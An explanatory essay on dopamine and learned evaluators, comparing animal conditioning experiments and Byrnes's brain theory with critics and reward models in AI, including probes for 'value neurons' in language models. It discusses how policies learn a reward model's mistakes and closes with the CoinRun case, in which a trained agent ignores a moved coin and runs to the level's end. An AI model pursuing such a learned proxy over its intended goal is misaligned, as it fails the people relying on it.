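Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with his circuit. The researchers trained mice on a sequence of one cue, a second cue and then a reward, and suppressed the mice's dopamine neurons in the interval between the second cue and the reward. In TD learning, an artificial dip like this should act as a negative prediction error and prevent learning. Every mouse learned the task anyway, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine release.

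Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested TD learning only with conventional assumptions about how an animal divides its experience into states. Other assumptions might fit their data, and there is no limit to how many one could try. That makes TD learning hard to refute, which helps defend it against their results but is also a weakness in a scientific theory.

Qian and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two accounts. After the mice had learned that odor A predicted water, one group also began to receive water without any odor. Another group received the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odor, C. The usual measure of contingency is the chance of water with odor A minus the chance without it. In both groups, this difference fell from 0.75 to 0.25, because the chance of water without odor A rose from 0 to 0.5 while the chance with it stayed at 0.75.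 The backward-looking version of the measure was also the same for both groups.

But licking after odor A fell only in the group that received the extra water without an odor, and the dopamine response to odor A fell much more in that group. In TD learning, the response to a cue is the value just after it minus the value just before it. If odor A raises the expected value from 0.1 to 0.7, the response is 0.6. If extra water raises the value of the waiting period before odor A to 0.3, the response is only 0.4. That value rises less when another odor always comes before the extra water, because the mouse still has to wait for that odor and then for the water.

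In the best-fitting model, a mouse waiting between trials gradually becomes more confident that the next one is about to start. Qian and colleagues chose that model's states by hand, so one could object that they tailored them to the data. They therefore also trained small neural networks on the sequence of odors and rewards, using only TD errors. The networks developed similar states without having them built in.

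The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) took these results as confirmation of the TD account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) disputes this. It suggests that if mice treat odors A and C as similar, then in the group with odor C some odor still precedes every reward, and that general association could protect the response to odor A. This is reasonable, since the networks that Qian and colleagues trained had almost identical internal responses to the two odors.

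*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) also favors the backward-looking account. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn that a tone predicted sugar water. Mice that waited about ten minutes needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. ANCCR predicts this scaling because it updates the association at each reward and has to make larger updates when rewards are rare. Standard TD learning treats the learning rate as a free setting. When Burke and colleagues added the same scaling to a TD model by hand, it fit the behavior much better, though still not as well as ANCCR. The scaling did not hold at one trial an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials rather than the predicted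 1.3.

In both accounts, an animal learns to expect a reward after a cue, so both are compatible with a learned evaluator. They disagree about how experience changes the evaluator. Byrnes's circuit updates its forecast whenever the context changes, while in ANCCR the backward association changes only when a reward arrives. If ANCCR is right, Byrnes's account of learning needs revision, even if the rest of his theory is correct.

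### Predictions about things other than reward

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn facts that have no value in themselves, which is another problem for the textbook theory. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats while the animals learned which events followed which cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed. Under the textbook theory, the cues should instead have become attractive in themselves, because a dopamine burst would only add value to whatever came before it. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in two parts of the striatum also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before those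 cues were linked to reward.

Animals also keep track of which reward a cue predicts. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, two cues predicted different foods, and the researchers then gave the animals one of the foods for free. The animals responded less only to the cue for that food. If they had learned only a general value, the free food should have made waiting more valuable and weakened their response to both cues. Similarly, when Burke and colleagues gave mice chocolate milk between sugar-water trials, the milk slowed learning about the sugar water much less than it should have if the mice had counted all rewards together.

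These results suggest that the brain predicts particular outcomes in addition to a single overall value. Byrnes's visceral predictors would do this, but so would a general model of the world that includes memories of tastes, smells and sounds.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) studied a dopamine signal that seems to be independent of reward. Mice listened to a burst of tones and went to a left or right port for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. In the tail (rear end) of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording. This response shrank as the mouse learned the task, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. It didn't change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

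Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the signal as an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. For example, if an action has a predicted probability of 0.2, taking it gives an error of 0.8. After many repetitions, the predicted probability might be 0.95 and the error only 0.05. The error strengthens the mouse's tendency to repeat what it did before in the same situation. Stimulating this dopamine input during a choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Mice without the input learned more slowly and performed worse.

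Greenstreet and colleagues explain habits differently from Byrnes. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he attributes the habits of heavily trained rats to valence that has moved from the outcome to the action, so that pressing a lever becomes appealing in itself. In the account by Greenstreet and colleagues, repetition can strengthen a habit without making the action seem good. Their modeling suggests that such a system can't by itself learn which actions lead to reward, so it would have to work alongside a reward-based system. It is still a clear case of a learned predictor with its own teaching signal, but that signal comes from the animal's own movements, whereas Byrnes's visceral predictors need signals from innate reactions.

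### Whether to call the brain a reinforcement learner

The neuroscientist Eli Sennesh objects to describing the brain in terms of reinforcement learning at all. According to Byrnes's notes on their argument, which Sennesh hasn't necessarily endorsed, the term wrongly suggests that reward is part of the environment, when the brain has to compute it from internal signals. It also suggests that animals maximize an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards.

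Byrnes replies that if the brain's algorithms appeared on a code-sharing site, AI researchers would call them reinforcement learning. The term itself came from psychology, where it referred to the finding that animals repeat actions that turn out well. He thinks he and Sennesh would mostly agree if he talked about the brain's "Bellman-solving system", named after the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the next reward and the next state's value.

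This disagreement is partly about words, since Byrnes places the reward function inside the brain and doubts that the brain computes a discounted sum. But saying that the brain does reinforcement learning can mislead people into assuming that it has a critic like the one in PPO, which outputs a single number and takes its reward from outside. The next experiment is hard to explain with such a critic.

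### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the cage wall. One lever, together with a sound, always came just before a squirt of salt water into the rat's mouth. The water contained 9% sodium chloride, about three times as much as seawater. A different lever predicted sugar water, and a control lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

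The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They did this the first time the lever appeared, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the control lever.

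Later the same day the rats did get the salty water, and they reacted as if they liked it. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, though the rats hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the test.

A critic that stores only a value for the lever can't explain the rat's first approach to the lever. Suppose each squirt of salt water counted as −1, and the lever's value settled near −1. The injections changed the rat's body but gave the critic no new outcome to learn from, so the value should have stayed there until the rat tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Giving the critic information about the body's sodium level doesn't help, because nothing in its training had shown what a severe deficiency would mean for this lever. Making the rat's motivation stronger in general doesn't help either, since multiplying −1 by a positive number never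 makes it positive.

Robinson and Berridge propose a formula that adds log κ to the cue's learned value, where κ represents the current state of the brain. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0. If sodium deficiency raised κ to 20, log κ would be about 3, and a learned value of −1 would become 2. The formula explains how the value's sign can change, but not why only the salt lever became attractive. That requires the brain to remember what each lever predicts, so Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats used a memory of the salty taste itself, separate from any memory of how good or bad it had been.

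In Byrnes's explanation, a visceral predictor learns that the lever means salt is coming, and its output is the same before and after the injections. The hardwired circuits that receive this prediction treat a strong salty taste as bad when the body has enough sodium, but when sodium is low, they issue positive valence and the rat approaches the lever. The rat doesn't have to learn that salt is good during a deficiency, because evolution has built that rule into the circuits.

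In other experiments rats failed to make the same kind of adjustment. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty but not hungry, they didn't prefer the lever unless they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes's explanation is again that visceral predictions fade quickly. The salt lever appeared for 8 seconds and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

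An experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983 seems to contradict this, because sodium-deficient rats pressed a lever more, even though they had to walk to the drink. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. The lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others. The other door opened by itself just as often. When the rats were later short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever equally often, so they hadn't connected it with salt in particular. Byrnes thinks the cage itself made them expect salt, which made whatever they thought of doing seem like a good idea, and the lever was an obvious thing to try.

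Byrnes also offers an alternative explanation for the Dead Sea result. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point, and their ordinary food probably tasted slightly salty. If so, their valence predictor could have learned from mild cases that salt is good when sodium is low, and applied this to the extreme case. He considers this explanation less likely but worth testing.

Even if he is right to reject it, the experiment strongly suggests only that rats can predict a salty taste and that innate circuits can evaluate the prediction according to the body's needs. The prediction could come from a dedicated salt predictor (a small circuit trained only on salt) or from a general memory of tastes, which is closer to what Robinson and Berridge describe.

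### Byrnes's proposed anatomy

Byrnes places most of the predictors in what some anatomists call the extended striatum, which includes the striatum proper, the lateral septum (a small region near the middle of the brain) and part of the amygdala. Each predictor would be a group of neurons of the striatum's main type, or of closely related types. It would receive context from the cortex and send its output to the hypothalamus, the brainstem or related areas. One or more dopamine neurons would carry the supervisor signal to the predictor, although Byrnes leaves open whether that signal is the correct answer or the error.

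The valence predictor would take up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents. Dozens to hundreds of visceral predictors would share a much smaller area, in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. For example, the genome might assign one small group of amygdala neurons to goosebumps in every human brain, while each person's experience would determine which thoughts activate that group.

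Some findings fit this layout. Byrnes cites Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who found that two groups of amygdala neurons with different embryonic origins respond in different circumstances and connect to different cells. Some dopamine neurons also respond to unpleasant events, as neurons that train a fear predictor should. In the salt experiment, Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of a separate set of rats for Fos, a protein that appears in recently active neurons. The combination of salt lever and sodium deficiency raised Fos most in the front half of the inner accumbens shell, by about 1,700%. Byrnes expects visceral predictors in several areas, including this one. However, this test used only 21 rats across four conditions, and Fos shows which cells were active but not what they computed.

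Other support is weaker still. Heimer and colleagues (2008) described the outputs from the accumbens shell and extended amygdala as a tangle of fibers that branch in all directions. Byrnes says he would expect this from hundreds of cell groups with hundreds of different targets, but many other wiring schemes would look the same. He also once cited the variety among dopamine neurons, but removed most of that argument after neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw pointed out a different explanation for one of the main studies. He says that everything he has read seems consistent with his hypothesis, but that he doesn't have very solid evidence either way.

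The evidence that animals learn to predict rewards, and that dopamine helps them do so, is about as strong as any in this field, though researchers still disagree about the learning rule. There is also good evidence that animals predict specific outcomes, and the salt experiment makes it likely that innate circuits can evaluate some of these predictions. The claim that each innate reaction has its own predictor, with its own loop and teaching signal, is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to find a group of neurons whose activity predicts one reaction, such as cortisol release, and show that the dopamine signal returning to those neurons follows that reaction even when the reaction is unrelated to reward.

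## Whether a brain predictor acts as a reward model or as a critic

If a brain does have a dedicated predictor for salty tastes or cortisol release, it could resemble either a critic or a reward model in AI, depending on where its output goes. A critic predicts reward and learns from the reward that follows. A reward model produces the reward used to train the rest of the system, so the system also learns the model's mistakes.

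### Upstream and downstream of the reward

Suppose people would give a certain kind of chatbot answer a score of 2. If the critic predicts 3 but the reward is 2, the prediction error is −1 and the critic's estimate falls toward 2. But if the reward model scores the answer 3, the critic learns to predict 3 and the policy learns to produce more answers like it. Nothing later in training reveals the mistake unless developers collect new human judgments.

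In Byrnes's theory, the valence guess is downstream, like a critic. It estimates how good a thought or plan will turn out to be, and the hardwired circuits correct it when they override it. The visceral predictors are upstream, like a reward model, because they send their outputs to those same circuits, which can override the valence guess on that basis. In Byrnes's reading of the Dead Sea experiment, a prediction of salt led the circuits to issue positive valence for a lever that the valence guess still rated as bad.

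Laughter is another of his examples. He thinks hardwired circuits produce laughter, which is pleasant, in response to a certain mix of arousal and calm. Learned predictors can supply both signals, so a person lying alone in bed can remember something funny and laugh, and the pleasure is a real reward even though a memory caused it.

### The unseen spider

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain why a brain would need a learned part upstream. A big spider nearby is bad for an animal's prospects whether or not the animal can see it. The genome can build a detector for a visible spider, because a skittering shape has a recognizable pattern of movement, but not for a hidden one, because the scene looks like an ordinary room. The two situations are similar only in the concepts they bring to mind.

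Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 from seeing a spider, and a learned evaluator generalizes from this to give −0.6 to the thought "a spider is near but unseen". The person then encounters hidden spiders several times, but none ever comes into view. The learning rate is 0.5.

If only the critic generalizes, each encounter with a hidden spider brings a reward of 0, because the spider detector doesn't detect it. The critic's estimate moves halfway to zero each time, from −0.6 to −0.3 and then to −0.15, so the person soon stops minding hidden spiders.

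Now suppose that an upstream predictor makes the generalization, and that it learns only when a spider is visible. At each encounter it outputs −0.6, and the hardwired circuits issue that as actual reward. The reward matches what the critic predicted, so the critic's prediction doesn't change.

Even with the predictor upstream, the fear would fade if the predictor also learned during these encounters. With the detector's 0 as its target, its output would halve each time and the reward would shrink with it. The critic's output would shrink a little later.

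| Encounter with a hidden spider | Critic's estimate if only the critic generalizes | Critic's estimate if an upstream predictor learns only when a spider is visible | Critic's estimate if an upstream predictor learns all the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.6 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −0.075 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The example slightly understates how well the critic would do, because hidden spiders sometimes come out. If one in ten did, the critic's estimate would settle around −0.1 instead of 0. That would accurately forecast the reward from seeing spiders, but it wouldn't measure the danger of being near them.

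The difference also affects how the person responds to a spider in plain view. With only a critic, shutting their eyes eventually raises the value from −1 to 0, the same as leaving the room. With the upstream predictor, shutting their eyes raises it only to −0.6, while leaving still raises it to 0, so the person has a reason to leave rather than just shut their eyes.

### When the upstream predictor should learn

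*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) had already proposed a way for the brain to control when such a predictor learns. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision, a simple learning rule would link the fear to Taylor Swift, because she was in their thoughts at the time. In Byrnes's account, the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and the predictor then learns from the new thoughts. Its learning rate is zero unless attention is on what the eyes are seeing, so during imagination or memory it still produces outputs but doesn't change.

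He is fairly confident in this idea, though less so than in the basic short-term predictor. He doesn't know how the brain would set the learning rate, but the brainstem might cancel the error signal, or a separate chemical such as acetylcholine might carry the instruction.

It is also hard to say exactly when learning should be on. A person searching a basement for a spider pays close attention to what they see. If the hardwired circuits treat every corner without a spider as a 0, the search itself will gradually reduce the fear.

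A stricter rule would allow learning only while the innate detector is firing. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a rule like this for a predictor that recognizes the presence of another person. But a spider predictor trained this way would have a target of −1 in every example and could fit them all by always outputting −1, so it also needs some examples without spiders.

Byrnes himself relies on such examples. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* asked why a spider that lands on an old exercise bike doesn't leave people afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes replied that it does leave a weak association, which presumably disappears after they see other bikes without incident. The predictor therefore has to be corrected by harmless bikes but not by hidden spiders, even though the innate detector is silent in both cases. His basic circuit suggests a partial answer,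 since it distinguishes a silent detector from an override to zero. The remaining question is what would trigger such an override for a bike but not for a basement with a spider in it.

The same issue comes up in a disagreement about empathy. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that a brain's learned reward model could generalize from the animal's own experiences to those of others, because it represents the two in similar ways. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes objects that the brain would unlearn this generalization, as it would unlearn the critic's −0.6. The objection holds for a critic that keeps learning, but not for an upstream predictor that stops learning at the right moments. Byrnes's own explanation of compassion for distant beings uses such a predictor.

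### Where the analogy fails

A reward model learns from human annotators and then trains a different system, whereas a visceral predictor learns from the reactions of the animal it belongs to. Those reactions can correct the predictor throughout the animal's life.

Those reactions aren't perfect labels, though. An innate spider detector responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so it will react to a centipede and miss an odd-looking venomous spider that keeps still. Similarly, an annotator can miss a factual error in an answer. A predictor that learns either set of labels perfectly can still be wrong about whether an animal is dangerous or an answer is correct.

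A visceral predictor's output also isn't a reward until hardwired circuits convert it into one. Suppose the salt predictor outputs 0.8 for a lever. The circuits might multiply this by −1 when the body has enough sodium and by +1 when it has too little, so the reward can change from −0.8 to +0.8 without any learning. In ordinary RLHF, a trained network does the whole mapping from text to score, so a reward model corresponds better to the predictor together with the circuit that uses its output. An engineer could build something similar by training a network to recognize salt and writing the sodium rule by hand.

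Valence acts like a reward during an override and like a value while the hardwired circuits defer to the valence guess, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. A textbook agent climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater would have a reward of 0 and a separate value of perhaps 0.9. In Byrnes's account, a single signal of 0.9 keeps the person climbing. Because that signal comes from the valence guess, a wrong guess can keep a bad plan going until the next override.

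The biggest departure from the textbook may be that people can get a reward just by thinking. For example, someone might feel pleasure on realizing that an important person's confusing remark an hour earlier was a compliment, though nothing outside their head has changed. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world. He thinks almost all reward functions in AI are behaviorist, with exceptions such as bonuses for curiosity. A typical reward model takes a chatbot's answer as input, not the activity inside the network that wrote it. Visceral predictors take thoughts as input, so in Byrnes's view the brain's reward function includes a crude tool for reading the brain's own learned concepts.

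### Human values as a critic's estimates

Seth Herd, a co-author of the 2020 dopamine model by Mollick and colleagues, gives the critic a much larger role. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd suggests that "values" may mean almost the same thing in people as in reinforcement learning, the main difference being that people can attach value to very abstract concepts. On his view, when someone says they value freedom, the concept of freedom would trigger a release of dopamine.

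Herd saw the danger in letting thoughts trigger such a signal, since an animal that could reward itself by imagining freedom would have little reason to seek it. Herd answers that the critic learns to distinguish a daydream from a plan that is likely to work. Rodents can learn something similar. If a red light normally predicts food, but no food comes when a blue light is also on, the dopamine system learns not to predict food when both are on. Byrnes, in contrast, treats rewards from thoughts as a normal part of how social drives work.

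One commenter objected that heroin would excite the critic, but most people don't want to take it. Herd replied that people think about what heroin would do to their lives, and the critic assigns those consequences a very low value. If the consequences don't come to mind, the critic's estimate may be high. Byrnes uses a similar example to separate reward from value. In his account, an addictive drug would produce high reward once someone took it, but the value function can assign the plan a low value beforehand. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which he describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values. In these terms, the commenter's objection was about the reward function, not the critic.

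The spider example poses a harder problem for Herd. According to *Social drives 1*, the brain promptly unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. Yet people keep wanting world peace for decades without getting it. If this desire is only a critic's estimate, something must keep rewarding it. The reward might come from the approval of like-minded friends, or the thought of peace might itself trigger a reward through upstream predictors, as Byrnes's theory allows.

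The same problem affects Herd's practical proposal. Herd hoped that developers of a brain-like AI could prompt it to think about human flourishing and then turn up the critic's weights on whatever concepts became active. But if they set the value to 1 and the reward function kept returning 0, three updates at a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the value to 0.125. The developers would have to change the reward function too, or stop the critic from learning. Herd acknowledges that the proposal doesn't stop values from shifting over time.

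Herd also notes that the dopamine response depends on what an animal is used to. Four food pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more than four, but only about 40% as much in one that has recently received ten. Herd concludes that people aren't maximizing any single fixed quantity. This also differs from a textbook critic, which estimates the sum of rewards on one scale.

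Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, made a related proposal. People form concepts that group together situations in which they have received rewards, and they come to value those concepts for their own sake. On this account, the brain stores at least part of its value function in the good or bad feeling attached to each concept. As evidence that feelings behave like values, Sotala describes how a fear of snakes can spread. Someone turns down a trip to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest one, and then about whatever might lead to such an occasion. TD learning passes value backward in the same way. But Sotala warned that wanting and liking can occur separately in the brain, so pleasant and unpleasant feelings may not capture the whole value function.

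In one family of psychological theories, an emotion follows from an appraisal, such as the judgment that something is gone forever. Losing a lover and losing a toy have little in common physically, but they can lead to the same appraisal and the same sadness. Sotala suggests that evolution made such emotions part of the reward function, in which case the reward depends on judgments that no simple innate detector could make. Byrnes's visceral predictors offer one explanation of how the brain might make them.

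The comparison reached a wider audience through Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When asked for the machine learning equivalent of emotions, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but that there was no great analogy because value functions didn't play a prominent role in AI at the time.

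Sutskever then suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way that evolution has hardcoded. This is closer to Byrnes's picture than the phrase "value function" implies, because a critic learns its estimates. The hardcoded part must be something else, such as the reward function or the circuits that turn predictions into reward. Sutskever also called the human value function very robust, apart from addiction, and thought that emotions work in many situations because they are simple. But he pointed out that hunger guides people badly where food is plentiful. The case of the man with brain damage doesn't show whether emotions belong to the critic or to the reward that trains it, since losing either could make decisions difficult.

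### Value neurons in language models

Language models seem to contain something like a critic even without an added value head. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the list of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads and writes. They call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a small separate network, a *probe*, to read the neurons in one layer and predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They trained it with the TD method, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

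Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it relied on least. The predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the neurons left, which they call *value neurons*. They tested the probe on four models and two sets of questions, before the model had written any of its answer. On average, it scored a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler probe that read all the neurons reached 60%, and question length alone reached 62%. For the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons. By the end of an answer, the value neurons' figure was mostly above 80%.

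To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model uses these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% of them to zero, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at about 75%. For one layer, they also tested recall of facts, which changed by less than 4 percentage points.

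These are large effects, but they don't show that the model was using an estimate of its own success. A model that gets 1.2% of problems right may have lost much more than that estimate. Xu and colleagues call the results preliminary. They note that their value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity, and that probes trained on different answers might pick out different neurons.

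They also looked for prediction errors. At the end of each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the problem several times and counted how often it succeeded. In the simplest case, with no discounting, a paragraph that raised the success rate from 20% to 70% had a prediction error of +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 30 percentage points in either direction. A small fraction of the neurons was again enough for the prediction, and they called these *dopamine neurons*. In their examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

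The name suggests more than the experiment measured. Dopamine changes what an animal learns, as the experiments with light show. Xu and colleagues showed that a probe can read something like a prediction error from the model's activity, but they didn't test whether the model learns from it.

The model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and the second probe chose the one with the highest score. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice and 67.3% for the best of the other methods. The scores affected which steps the model took but didn't change its weights. If developers trained the model to raise those scores, the probe would become a reward model, and the model would also learn the probe's mistakes.

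## Accidental correlates that learned evaluators pick up

A reward model's mistakes often start as a coincidence in its training data. Suppose a diner has only ever eaten risotto at one restaurant, which has red tablecloths. A simple evaluator might predict food by adding a weight for the risotto, w₁, to a weight for the tablecloth, w₂. It will fit every past meal as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1, whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. The choice of weights doesn't matter until the diner sees a red tablecloth somewhere else, without risotto, and the prediction is w₂ alone. More meals at the same restaurant won't correct w₂. Its learned value depends on how the evaluator learns, which cue it met first, and which cues it detects most easily.

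### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, studied how rats divide credit between two cues. Hungry rats learned to press a bar for food. While they pressed, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin divided the number of presses during the signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect on pressing, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

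Rats that received eight shocks, each preceded by the light and noise together, were very afraid of the light alone, with a median ratio of 0.05. Another group had the same eight trials after 16 trials in which the noise alone preceded the shock. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, almost the same as in rats for which the light had never preceded a shock. Their earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

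These rats noticed a change when the light first joined the noise, contrary to Kamin's first guess that they hadn't noticed the light. The median ratio in 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15. They could also learn about the light when it signaled something new. One trial of the combination without a shock raised the ratio to 0.31, compared with 0.02 in rats that heard only the noise without a shock.

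Pearce and Hall (1980) cite blocking as evidence that pairing a cue with an outcome isn't always enough for learning. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had proposed a rule in 1972 that explains why:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of one cue's association with the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the most learning the outcome can support. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so the cues share one prediction error. If the noise already predicts the shock, no error is left to produce learning about the light.

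For example, let αβ be 0.2 for both cues and λ be 1. In rats that start with the combination, each cue gains 0.2 on the first trial. The error is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so each gains 0.12 on the second trial. After eight trials, each has a strength of 0.49. In rats that first have 16 trials with the noise alone, the noise reaches 0.97. The error is therefore 0.03 when the light is added, and eight more trials raise the light to 0.01.

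| Training before the test | Kamin's ratio for the light (lower means more fear) | Light's strength under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 light and noise | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 16 noise, then 8 light and noise | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 24 noise | 0.44 | 0 |
| 8 light and noise, then 16 noise | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The rule predicts that rats in the last group would fear the light as much as rats in the first group did, but they feared it less. Kamin attributed the difference to the four days that passed before the last group was tested.

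Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to replicate it. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes these failures to their methods, including how noticeable and independent the cues were. Kamin had suspected that blocking requires two cues that the animal learns about separately and roughly equally well.

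Blocking keeps animals from learning to respond to every cue that happens to accompany an outcome, but it favors whichever cue they learned first. If the light had been the real cause of the shock and the noise a coincidence, the rats would still have ignored the light. Blocking can occur even when animals learn about the first cue indirectly. In an experiment in *How common is a common error term?*, rats learned about a noise only through its link to another cue that predicted the outcome, and the noise still blocked learning about a light.

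Wagner and three colleagues showed in 1968 that animals' response to a cue also depends on how well the cues presented with it predict the outcome, which psychologists call *relative validity*. A light always appeared with one of two tones, and the outcome followed on half of all trials. For one group of animals, the outcome always followed the first tone and never the second. For the other group, it followed each tone half the time. The light predicted the outcome equally well in both groups, but the first group, for which the tones were better predictors, responded to it much less.

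The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain this only if learning is faster when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't. Without that assumption, the light ends at the same strength in both groups. The light is present on every trial, so if all cues are equally noticeable, its strength equals the combined strengths of the two tones. When the tones are informative, the light and first tone must add up to 1 and the light and second tone to 0, which puts the light at 1/3. When the tones are uninformative, the light and either tone add up to 1/2 on average, which also puts the light at 1/3. If the learning rate β is twice as large when the outcome occurs, the light settles at about 0.44 in the group with uninformative tones and stays at 0.33 in the other.

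### Taste, illness and built-in limits

Innate biases can help an animal learn which of two cues matters when the cues always occur together, a case that competition between cues can't resolve. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweet water and made a light and a noise come on as they drank. Some rats then received a shock and others became ill. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats later avoided "bright, noisy" water but not sweet water, while the sick rats avoided sweet water but not bright, noisy water. Garcia and other colleagues then found the same pattern with food pellets, in which shock made rats avoid a pellet size and illness made them avoid a taste.

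The original experiment lacked important controls, according to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, but later research supplied them.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't reproduce this result, because α belongs to the cue and β to the outcome. If taste has a higher α than light, rats should learn faster about taste whether the outcome is illness or shock. The rule would need a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome. In Byrnes's circuit, the genome could have a similar effect by giving a nausea predictor strong inputs from taste and weak ones from sight and hearing. A rat with that wiring would rarely blame its illness on a noise. It would also be slow to learn if a noise did predict illness.

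### Pigeons that peck away their food

Innate wiring can also turn an accurate prediction into a bad action. In an experiment by Brown and Jenkins, a key lit up just before grain arrived. Pecking the key did nothing, yet 68 of 70 pigeons pecked it within 160 trials. Williams and Williams then used a procedure known as *omission training*, which Lewon and Domjan (2026) describe in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. The key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the bird pecked the key, which canceled the grain for that trial. All ten birds that had this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept doing so.

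The light did predict food when the pigeons left it alone, so their evaluator wasn't assigning value to an irrelevant cue. But the prediction itself seems to have triggered pecking, which cancelled the food. If a bird's chance of pecking equals the light's value, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, then food follows on a fraction 1 − V of trials. The value stops changing at V = 0.5, where the evaluator has no average error left to correct, and the bird loses half its food indefinitely.

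Sanabria and colleagues later found much less persistent pecking under a slightly different procedure. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) suggests that the birds themselves differed. Its model combines a planning system, which learns that pecking cancels the food, with a system that attaches value directly to objects such as the key. Simulated birds kept pecking if they relied mostly on the second system and refrained if they relied mostly on planning. But Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model by hand, and because they used the same simulated task for both experiments, they didn't test how much the change of procedure mattered.

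### An agent that learned to go right

The best-known AI example of an accidental correlate comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a small network to play it. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully and ran to the end of the level, often going straight past the coin.

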